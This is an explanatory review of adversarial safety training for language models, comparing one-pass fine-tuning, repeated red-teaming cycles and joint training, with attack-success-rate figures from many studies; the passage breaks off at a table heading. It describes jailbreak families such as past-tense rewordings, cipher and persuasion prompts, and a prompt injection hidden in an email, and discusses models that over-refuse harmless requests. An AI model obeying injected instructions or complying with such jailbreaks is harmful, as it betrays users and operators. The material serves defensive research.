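# Sequential adversarial training of language models: where it leaves gaps, and how repeated red-teaming cycles and joint training compare

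## Adversarial training and its three schedules

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs built to make it fail, so that it becomes more robust. For a language model, those inputs are prompts that draw out harmful answers, and the model learns to answer them safely. Developers usually work in two separate phases. They first gather or generate prompts that make the model misbehave, then fine-tune the model to resist them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequential adversarial training and describes it as current practice. A developer can run the two phases once, repeat them, or merge them by generating new attacks while the model trains.

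### Models, attacks and judges

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows and shapes how the model answers people. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with the answers it should produce, and training makes those answers more probable. Preference-based training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to a reference copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

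All three training methods can be used for safety training, and the choice of method is separate from the choice of schedule. DPO, for instance, often uses a dataset collected in advance, but Paulus and colleagues apply it to answers the model has just generated.

The attacks fall into two broad kinds, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformation in which the attacker starts with a plain harmful request and changes its wording, or the settings the model runs under, until the model complies. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the tool results that an agent processes. For example, an email that a user wants summarised might contain hidden text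 telling the agent to send internal messages to an outsider. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's system card uses the term more broadly, calling a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions a direct injection and the hidden kind an indirect one.

Every version of the training has three roles. The attacker is the model, algorithm or person that writes the prompts. The defender is the language model that the developers want to make safer. The judge, usually a classifier or another language model, labels each response as harmful, helpful or a refusal. The attacker usually starts from a seed prompt, which is a plain request, and rewrites it into an attack with the same intent.

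Some seed prompts are deliberately harmless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a request for a program that deletes government files with a request for one that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the second request to look suspicious while keeping it harmless. Without such seeds, a defender could win every round by refusing everything. This would lead to over-refusal, which Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 defines as refusing requests that are unlikely, on balance, to cause harm. A safety figure therefore means little without a second figure for harmless requests. For this purpose, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports benign compliance, the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model does not refuse.

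### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. However, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, in jailbreaking studies it normally means the share of attack goals that the attacker reached, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

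$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A defender that fails 5% of the time on a single attempt fails about 40% of the time ($1-0.95^{10}$) against an attacker with ten attempts. The same defender fails more than 99% of the time against an attacker with a hundred attempts.

Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an older study of Llama 2, a model from 2023, in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had drawn 392 responses for each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the second had drawn only one. If each draw has a 1% chance of success, 392 draws will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The researchers also sent unmodified harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers increased, and reached 83%. The best of the elaborate attacks in an earlier survey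 had scored 88% on that model, though under a different judge.

The formula itself needs care, because real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong injections of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% and 99%. The gap is wider in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5, where attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and the extra safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 40 scenarios, and the attackers broke 11. (With the safeguards on, they broke none.)

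This is probably because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$, rises more slowly as $p$ grows, so for a given average $p$, the rate over many attempts is lower when the risk is concentrated in a few scenarios than when it is spread thinly. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings, the average single-attempt rate barely moved except at the highest settings, but more requests gained a small chance of success, so the best-of-many rate rose. Converting a single-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the risk is spread, and two defenders with the same single-attempt rate can hold up quite differently against a persistent attacker.

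Errors by the judge distort the measurement as well. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe responses that it flags wrongly. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This matters for adversarial training, which changes how the defender phrases its answers. Paulus and colleagues train their defender to respond to harmful requests with safe information on a related subject. A judge that recognizes only flat refusals could plausibly mistake such an answer for compliance.

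### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad W(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta).$$

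Here $x$ is an image drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ is large when the model answers wrongly. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, here changes to the pixels too small to matter to a human viewer. $W$ is the loss under the worst permitted attack on one image, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages it over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimisation to choose weights that keep $W$ low on average.

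If the loss inside the brackets is close to zero, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds, but an attack outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might. This guarantee holds only if the inner problem has been solved. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that they had solved it, but they restarted a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the results had very similar losses. This is good evidence that the search was not missing much worse cases, at least none that a method of the same type would find.

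Neither condition carries over neatly to language. The seed prompt takes the place of $x$ and a rewriting takes the place of $\delta$, but there is no agreed small distance within which a rewriting must stay. Paulus and colleagues instead limit the attacker with a judge that checks whether the rewritten prompt keeps the intent of the seed, and an unfaithful rewriting can never win a comparison. That still permits an enormous set of attacks, and no search covers more than a small part of it. In practice, training replaces the inner maximum with the worst attack that the particular attacker found. A defender can do very well against that attack and still be vulnerable to one of a different style.

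The worst attack in the formula depends on $\theta$. When the defender's weights change, the prompt that used to hurt it most may no longer work, and a different prompt may now be the worst. Mądry and colleagues therefore compute the attack against the current network and train on the result. Taken literally, the objective requires new attacks after every update. Training on older attacks is an approximation, and the schedules differ in how old they let the attacks become.

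### Three schedules as one loop

All three schedules follow the same loop:

1. The attacker adapts to the current defender and rewrites the seed prompts into attacks.
2. The defender answers, and the judge marks the answers.
3. The developers update the defender $N$ times on these attacks, usually with harmless prompts mixed in.
4. The loop returns to the first step, or training ends.

The number $N$ is the refresh interval, the number of defender updates between one renewal of the attacks and the next. Counting updates from zero, at update $t$ the defender trains on attacks aimed at the version of itself that existed at update $N\lfloor t/N\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacks are thus never more than $N-1$ updates out of date. Suppose that a whole training run has 1,000 updates:

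| Schedule | When the attacks change | Example of $N$ | Greatest age of an attack, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass training | Never | 1,000 | 999 |
| Iterated cycle | After each round of fine-tuning | 200 | 199 |
| Joint training | Every step or every few steps | 1 to 10 | 0 to 9 |

The first row makes one-pass training look better than it is. Its prompts often come from human writers or from attacks on other models, so they weren't designed to attack the model being trained.

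The refresh interval runs from one adaptation of the attacker to the next, whether that means retraining an attacker model, running a new search or sending a human team back to work. New prompts alone do not count as a renewal. An attacker model can word its prompts differently at every step while its weights stay frozen, which adds variety but does not adapt the attacker to changes in the defender.

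For some years, attacks took so long to produce that the intervals between new attacks had to be long. Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods which renewed attacks during training had to optimise each prompt separately, sometimes for hours. A trained attacker model writes a prompt about as quickly as any language model writes a short text, which has made very short intervals practical for language models of moderate size.

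### The several meanings of "sequential"

The literature does not use these names consistently. Paulus and colleagues use "sequential" for an iterated cycle, which trains the attacker, trains the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeats until some criterion is met. They contrast this with their own method, which updates an attacker model and a defender model concurrently. Liu and colleagues also describe a repeated loop of attack and repair as sequential, but their comparison baseline, Defender-Only, learns from a static set of attacks. Beating that baseline is evidence against one-pass training, but it leaves open how a well-run iterated cycle would have done.

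Labels for joint training are used just as loosely. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) presents an "iterative training method" in which attacker and defender "co-evolve", combining a term associated with sequential training and one associated with joint training. Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method co-training, although it freezes the attacker and the defender in turn, for ten steps each in the full recipe. Paulus and colleagues call the same kind of alternation sequential, though their rounds are much longer. The original procedure for image classifiers also alternates, solving the attacker's problem before updating the model.

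The schedules therefore differ in degree. Attacks become more stale in a run with $N=200$ than in one with $N=10$, but there is no natural cutoff between them. The refresh interval $N$ describes a run more usefully than the schedule's label does, and a claim that joint training beats sequential training is hard to interpret without knowing $N$ for both.

Even then, published methods seldom differ in $N$ alone. Liu and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and defender, with zero-sum rewards. Paulus and colleagues use two separate models whose goals are not strictly opposed. If one defender is safer than another, the difference may come from these choices, the strength of the attacker or the training data, and the schedule may contribute little.

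A developer needs to know how the finished model will fare against attacks that were not in its training. Good results on the training attacks are weak evidence of this, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. One harder test uses a held-out attack family, a kind of attack with no examples in the training. Another uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker searches for inputs that defeat the finished model. Shorter refresh intervals take more computation, make training less stable and may increase over-refusal. The question is whether they also make a model more robust to unseen attacks, and how large these drawbacks are.

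## Fine-tuning once against a fixed set of attacks

One-pass training is the simplest of the three schedules. The developers collect attacks, fine-tune the defender on them and stop, so how well the model holds up depends mostly on choices made before training begins. WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses that accompanied *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), illustrates most of the usual steps on a large scale. When it appeared, AI companies kept their safety training data private, even for models whose weights they published.

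### Collecting the attacks

The seed prompts determine which kinds of harm the training covers. Developers can take them from an existing benchmark, which is quick, but the list is short and the benchmark can no longer fairly test the trained model. They can also have a language model write them. For WildJailbreak, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories. This covers many kinds of harm with little effort, but a harm missing from the categories will probably be missing from the seeds too.

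The next step turns the seeds into attacks. Human red-teamers can invent tactics that nobody has catalogued, but their time is expensive. The WildJailbreak team collected human tactics more cheaply from two public logs of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack the chatbots. The researchers kept about 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model, then used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in them. Grouping similar tactics left about 5,700 distinct ones.

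An ordinary language model prompted to rewrite the seed produces many attacks quickly. For WildJailbreak, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B rewrote the seeds using two to seven randomly drawn tactics at a time. Algorithms that search for an attack string piece by piece are much slower. The team estimated that one well-known algorithm would need about 15 hours on a single graphics processor to produce 30 candidates for one request.

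A trained attacker learns from which of its own prompts succeed. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe one that OpenAI built mainly for prompt injections. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when prompted for a single attack. GPT-Red, which could try its attacks on the defender before submitting one, succeeded in far more scenarios. However, training it used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. A trained attacker can also become repetitive. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it started from.

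Developers then decide which attacks to keep. They can test every attack on the defender. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. The WildJailbreak team instead removed attacks that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. This made the dataset usable for any model, but it did not show that the attacks would work on a particular one.

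Many attacks in a fixed set do not work on newer models. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 harmful attacks from WildJailbreak and drew 64 answers to each from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. For 2,607 of the attacks, none of the 64 answers was harmful. The researchers discarded these because the model had nothing to correct, along with five attacks that succeeded every time, because the model had produced no safe answers to train on. Fewer than half of the original prompts remained.

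### Responses, harmless prompts and the training run

Supervised fine-tuning requires a safe response for each attack. A stronger model can write it, or developers can reuse a safe answer that the defender has already given. Gupta and colleagues reused the defender's answers, which requires no outside model but fails on prompts that the defender never answers safely. For WildJailbreak, GPT-3.5 wrote detailed refusals of the plain harmful requests, and the team used the same refusals for the attack versions. This teaches the model to respond to the underlying request, however it is disguised.

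A fixed refusal sentence is easy to produce and easy for a judge to recognise, but it can also encourage the model to refuse too much. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusal sentences followed by an explanation with models trained on the explanation alone. The latter complied more often with harmless requests that looked harmful. Varying the refusal sentence among 15 phrasings helped, but less than leaving it out.

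Training on longer responses can also improve safety on attacks outside the training data. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests, paired with either direct refusals or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a refusal. With direct refusals, persuasion attacks succeeded 92% of the time and past-tense rewordings 50%. With reasoned refusals, these rates fell to 44% and 17%. The drawback is longer outputs, since the model must write out its reasoning before each answer.

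Developers add harmless prompts to the training data to prevent over-refusal. Ordinary conversations help preserve the model's general behaviour, but they don't teach it to distinguish an attack from a harmless request in similar wording. WildJailbreak therefore includes 50,050 plain harmless requests and 78,706 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. In the WildJailbreak experiments, a model trained only on the harmful half of the data refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in that style, while a model trained on both halves refused 1.6%.

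The same remedy worked less well for Gupta and colleagues. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct only on the attacks that succeeded most often, its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts lowered the rate to 49.0%, still more than twice the starting level. It also raised the ASR on WildJailbreak's test attacks from 2.1% to 5.1%, compared with 11.5% before this training. Part of the difference may be because their model had already been through Meta's safety training, whereas the WildJailbreak team started from a base model and mixed in far more general data.

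In the last step, the WildJailbreak team used supervised fine-tuning to train the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 safety examples, the latter divided equally among the four kinds. Reinforcement learning would have removed the need for written responses, but a one-pass run would still train on stored attacks, as in the Defender-Only baseline of Liu and colleagues.

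Researchers still use WildJailbreak for both training and testing. Gupta and colleagues used it for both, and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* used its harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. Its test attacks were generated by the same method as its training attacks, so for a model trained on the dataset, they measure robustness to new examples of familiar attacks.

### Where the gaps come from

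**The training loss is an average.** Let $x_i$ be one of $n$ stored attacks and $y_i$ its safe response. One-pass training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Fine-tuning once against a fixed set of attacks removes the inner maximum from the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Each stored attack counts equally, so each family of attacks counts in proportion to its share of the dataset. A real attacker can choose attacks in different proportions.

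The following numbers are invented. Suppose the training attacks come from families A, B and C, and family D does not appear in the data.

| Attack family | Share of training attacks | ASR after training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| B | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| C | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| D | 0% | 50% | 0 points |

The average success rate over the training attacks is 4.6%, but an attacker who knows only the three training families can use C and succeed 30% of the time, and one who also knows D can succeed 50% of the time. Eliminating the remaining failures on A would lower the average by 1.6 points, slightly more than eliminating every failure on C, so developers who look only at the average have little reason to concentrate on C. Weighting the three families equally would raise the average to 14% and make the problem with C more visible,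 but the average would still exclude D.

Training on the hardest stored attacks moves the average closer to the worst case. Gupta and colleagues compared training on the hardest half of their usable attacks with training on a random half, adding the same harmless prompts to each. The 8B model's ASR on WildJailbreak was 5.1% with the hardest half and 7.9% with the random half. However, the model trained on the hardest half also refused 49.0% of the dataset's jailbreak-style harmless prompts, compared with 30.0% for the model trained on the random half. Selecting hard examples also cannot help with an attack family that is absent from the pool.

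**The attacks may come from an older model.** In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested GPT-4o with attack strings that other researchers had optimised against Vicuna, an older open model. According to one judge, the strings worked for 47% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o. When they reworded the requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts each, the same judge found that 65% of the requests succeeded on GPT-4o. A training set made from the older strings would have contained almost no examples of what GPT-4o still got wrong.

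Old attacks can still be useful against a new model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports tests of 33 jailbreak attacks on 20 open models. Attacks transferred better between models with similar internal representations of harmless prompts, and attacks that were stronger against the original model also transferred better. A stored set of attacks is therefore likely to stay relevant for longer when the new model closely resembles the old one.

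**The model can learn surface features.** If every role-play prompt in the training set is harmful, the model can lower its loss by refusing role-play. It will then refuse harmless stories and may still comply with harmful requests in another style. Gupta and colleagues found evidence of the unnecessary refusals. Their model trained on hard attacks refused 83.8% of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmless prompts, while a control model trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts refused 32.4%. Fine-tuning in general therefore cannot account for most of the increase in refusals.

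The WildJailbreak experiments suggest that both effects can come from the same shortcut. On the dataset's own test attacks, the model trained only on harmful data had an ASR of 0.2%, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on the full mix. But on a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the harmful-only model had an ASR of 36.7%, compared with 14.0% for the full-mix model. The harmless examples seem to have made the model more robust to unfamiliar attacks, perhaps because refusing everything in a certain style no longer worked in training. This explanation isn't certain, because the full mix also contained more kinds of data and probably more examples.

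Wang and colleagues looked for the shortcut by comparing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, across different kinds of request. After the model was trained on direct refusals, its activations for plain harmful requests were well separated from those for harmless ones, but its activations for unseen jailbreaks overlapped with the harmless group. This is consistent with the model having learned to recognise the style of its training requests, although comparing activations does not prove what caused an individual answer.

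**The training signal runs out.** Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and compares several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are safe, their rewards are equal and the comparison gives the model no direction in which to change. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, only about 15% of groups of eight contain a harmful answer, and the other 85% provide no training signal about safety.

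Supervised fine-tuning does not stop so sharply, because the model can always become a little more confident in the stored response. But further training on attacks that already fail mostly reinforces answers that were already safe. The usable attacks in the study by Gupta and colleagues were already close to failing every time. For the 8B model, 76% of the easier half had produced a harmful answer in at most three of 64 attempts. At this stage, a developer can train for longer and see the training score improve slightly without finding any new weakness.

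### How much protection carries over

Some protection extends beyond the exact prompts in the training set to new requests of the same kind. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on rewordings of 50 different requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of the mix, the attack success rate fell to zero, but over-refusal reached 22%.

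Refusal training carried over poorly from one tense to another. Across 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o answered 1% in their direct form and 57% after a single past-tense rewording. With 20 past-tense rewordings per request, the rate rose to 88%, as judged by GPT-4. Future-tense rewordings reached 61%. Yet earlier studies cited by Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. How similar two requests seem to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether refusal training will carry over between them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses, though they did not test this directly.

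GPT-4o is now an old model, and a developer can patch this particular rewording by training on examples of it, but the more general problem remains. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attack datasets from people, prompted models and real misuse are too small, and that models quickly overfit to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

The WildJailbreak experiments better show what a large and varied dataset can do. Before safety training, the model's ASR was 71.0% on the dataset's test attacks and 66.0% on the separate jailbreak templates. Training on the full mix cut these figures to 1.7% and 14.0%. The improvement on the separate templates is substantial, although their remaining ASR is about eight times that of the test attacks.

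Training on plain requests alone cut the ASR on direct harmful requests from 59.1% to 1.9%, but on WildJailbreak's attacks it cut the ASR only from 71.0% to 57.5%. Training on attacks alone left the ASR on direct requests at 20.8%. A developer who drops plain requests from training because they look too easy may therefore leave the model vulnerable to them.

The strongest evidence for carry-over comes from a method that differs from ordinary fine-tuning. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads to strengthen or weaken. (Attention heads are components that pass information between parts of a text.) Trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected an average of 96.44% of test attacks. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised the average only to 96.58%. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. The defence could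 still be weak against one family of attacks despite the high average, and it isn't clear that fine-tuning the whole model would carry over equally well.

A lower attack success rate (ASR) on outside attacks can also come from indiscriminate refusal. Gupta and colleagues trained an 8B model on hard attacks alone, which reduced its ASR on WildGuardMix, a separate set of attacks, from 3.2% to 0.3%. But the model also refused about 80% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts in the same collection. After they added harmless prompts to the training, the ASR was 2.9%, close to the original rate. With harmless prompts included, the 3B model's ASR fell further, from 6.5% to 1.8%, but that model refused even more of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts.

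The clearest warning sign is a low score on the kind of prompt used in training beside high scores on other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 base models to refuse plain harmful requests and repeated the training with a larger dataset. The small dataset had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful examples, and the large one had 5,000 and 30,000. Only plain requests appeared in training, and the ASRs afterwards were:

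| Test | 8B, small dataset | 8B, large dataset | 70B, small dataset | 70B, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Cipher prompts | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past-tense rewordings | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

For the 8B model, more data halved the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests, but three of the four unseen attack families succeeded more often. The 70B model became noticeably more resistant to past-tense rewordings and persuasion, so the extra data had some wider benefit. Even so, its ASR was 94.5% on cipher prompts, despite being only 1.5% on plain requests. An automated attack in which another model repeatedly revises its prompts succeeded 96% of the time against the 8B model and 94% against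 the 70B model.

The models were often able to give a safe answer to these attacks but did not do so reliably. When Wang and colleagues drew 64 answers to each prompt and scored only the best one, the 8B model's ASR on the jailbreak templates fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. This unreliability matters in deployment because a persistent attacker can keep trying until the model gives an unsafe answer.

These models had received a deliberately narrow form of safety training, so their results should not be taken as typical of commercial models. In the same study, jailbreak templates succeeded 2% of the time against Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had Meta's own safety training, and cipher prompts never succeeded. Past-tense rewordings still succeeded 21% of the time and persuasion 32%. Meta's training may have generalised better, or it may have included attacks similar to the ones the model resisted. An outside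 evaluator cannot tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

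## Repeating the cycle of red-teaming and fine-tuning

After a single round of red-teaming and fine-tuning, nobody has attacked the fine-tuned model. In an iterated cycle, developers attack that model, train it on the attacks that still work, and repeat. The attacks can then follow the model's current weaknesses, which a stored dataset cannot do. How much this helps depends on several choices that differ between published studies.

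### The procedure

Let $M_0$ be the original defender and $M_t$ the defender after $t$ rounds. One round runs as follows:

1. Freeze $M_t$ and adapt the attacker to it, by training an attacker model, running a search or sending human red-teamers back to work.
2. Attack $M_t$ on a set of training goals, let the judge mark the responses, and store the attacks that succeed.
3. Pair each stored attack with a safe response and mix in harmless prompts.
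4. Fine-tune on this data to produce $M_{t+1}$.
5. Attack $M_{t+1}$ afresh, on goals that were not used in training, and measure over-refusal.
6. Stop if the results meet a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise return to step 1 with $M_{t+1}$.

The fifth step is easy to do badly. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to add readable suffixes to harmful requests. They used it to write 2,000 attacks on Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and fine-tuned Mistral once to refuse them. They first retested Mistral with the same attacker, which had not adapted to the fine-tuned model. Its success rate on validation requests fell from 93.3% to 1.9% with six attempts per request, and from 58.7% to zero with one. The researchers then resumed the attacker's training against the fine-tuned model, and its single-attempt success rate rose to roughly a third of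 what it had been against the original.

The judging method may also have overstated the defender's robustness. By default, the researchers counted an attack as a failure if the response contained a stock refusal phrase, and the fine-tuning had taught the model to produce such phrases.

In their later paper on joint training, Paulus and colleagues cite AdvPrompter as an example of the standard sequential procedure. But the 2024 AdvPrompter experiment ran only one cycle and left further cycles to future work, so it provides no evidence on what later rounds contribute.

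### A new attacker or the same one again

In most published cycles, the attacker carries over from one round to the next so that it can build on what it has learned. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that it does in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. Their attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which they gave strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks. In each round, the attacker studied its failed attempts, proposed new strategies and then trained on its successes. Its target was RR, an open model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. The team also tested each version of the attacker on LAT, another hardened model that was not used in the training. The attacker's success rate against LAT rose from 39% to 57% after the first round and to 60% after the second.

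A falling success rate against the defender could mean that the defender has become stronger or that the attacker has become worse, and this kind of outside target helps distinguish the two. Here the attacker was still improving slightly against LAT, so the defender's gains are unlikely to be due to a weaker attacker.

An attacker model carried over from one round to the next can also keep producing attacks similar to its earlier ones. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) first trained its attacker on pairs of hand-written prompts that shared a risk category and a style, so that it learned to answer one malicious prompt with another of the same kind. In later rounds, the attacker learned to turn the previous round's successful prompts into new ones. This keeps testing known weaknesses but does little to make the attacker search for others. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) counters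 this by rewarding its attacker for diversity in wording and meaning as well as for drawing out harmful answers.

A new attacker attacks in different ways but takes time to train. AdvPrompter needed about 16 hours on two data-centre graphics processors for each target of 7 billion parameters. Results also depend heavily on which model is used as the attacker. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues tried, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model, reached only 8% against RR after a round of training. A reasoning model of the same size reached 52%, and one twice that size reached 78%. A developer who had used only the chat model might have concluded that RR needed little further work. One sensible compromise is to keep the same attacker throughout training and use a different one for measurement.

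### Which attacks to use and which model to fine-tune

The choice of data and the choice of starting model are linked. If developers fine-tune the latest defender, they can train it on the newest attacks alone, although it may then forget earlier lessons. If they start again from the original model, they need the attacks from every round, because $M_0$ has learned from none of them. Suppose that each round adds $n$ attacks. Over $T$ rounds, the two approaches process

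$$nT\qquad\text{and}\qquad n(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{nT(T+1)}{2}$$

attacks respectively. The difference is modest for four rounds ($4n$ against $10n$) and large for thirty ($30n$ against $465n$). Pooling also dilutes the newest attacks, which make up only $1/T$ of the final round's attack data. A developer can give them more weight, or continue from the latest model and mix in a sample of older attacks.

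Wang and colleagues restart from the original model in every round to limit forgetting. Their results suggest that this may also keep side effects from accumulating, since most of the damage came in the first round. The defender's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 69.5% after the first round and to 68.5% after the second. Its instruction-following score fell from 60.1% to 54.0% and then stayed level. The average over all general benchmarks barely changed, mainly because one coding score rose from 28.7% to 42.7%. However, there was no comparison version that continued from the latest model, so it is uncertain whether restarting limited the later damage.

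The other multi-round studies continue from the latest defender. They differ in how far they let it move. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, preference training holds the defender near a copy of the original model throughout. Guo and colleagues instead hold it near the model that began the round, so small movements can add up over many rounds. Their method trains on whole conversations. At a given point $s$ in a conversation, the defender writes two alternative answers, $y$ and $y'$, and each version of the conversation then runs to its end. The defender learns by least squares to satisfy

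$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)\approx R-R'.$$

Here $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ give the answer probabilities before and after the update, and $R$ and $R'$ are the rewards for the two completed conversations. A larger $\eta$ permits a larger change in these probabilities. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the model can learn to avoid an early answer that looks harmless but leads to a harmful one several turns later.

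Ge and colleagues depart from the rule of training the defender on successful attacks, and use those attacks to train the attacker instead. They train the defender only on those of its own answers that two reward models score as both safe and helpful, so a bare refusal can be excluded as unhelpful. In the middle rounds the defender generates one answer per prompt, so a successful attack leaves no safe answer to train on, and the defender must generalise from attacks that it resisted.

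The team filled this gap in the first and last rounds. In the first round, when safe answers were scarce, they generated extra ones by placing a safety instruction before each prompt. They later dropped this method because it made the improved model overcautious. In the last round, they drew several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed.

### What the rounds achieved

Repeated adversarial training is older than jailbreaks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that a classifier passed as safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues used adversarial training to improve a filter meant to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. Contractors with a search tool then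 needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13, and those without it needed 44, up from 20. These were new attacks on the finished filter, but of the same kinds used to train it.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, also from 2022, describes the longest of these early cycles. Over 20 rounds, Eric Wallace and colleagues collected adversarial examples for judging whether one text follows from another. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts than models trained on ordinary examples, which is good evidence that adversarial data helps on a separate test. However, all three studies trained classifiers, which have far fewer ways to fail than models that write free text.

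For language models that write answers, the studies differ most in how they tested the result:

| Study | Rounds | Attacks by the cycle's own attacker | Other tests of the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
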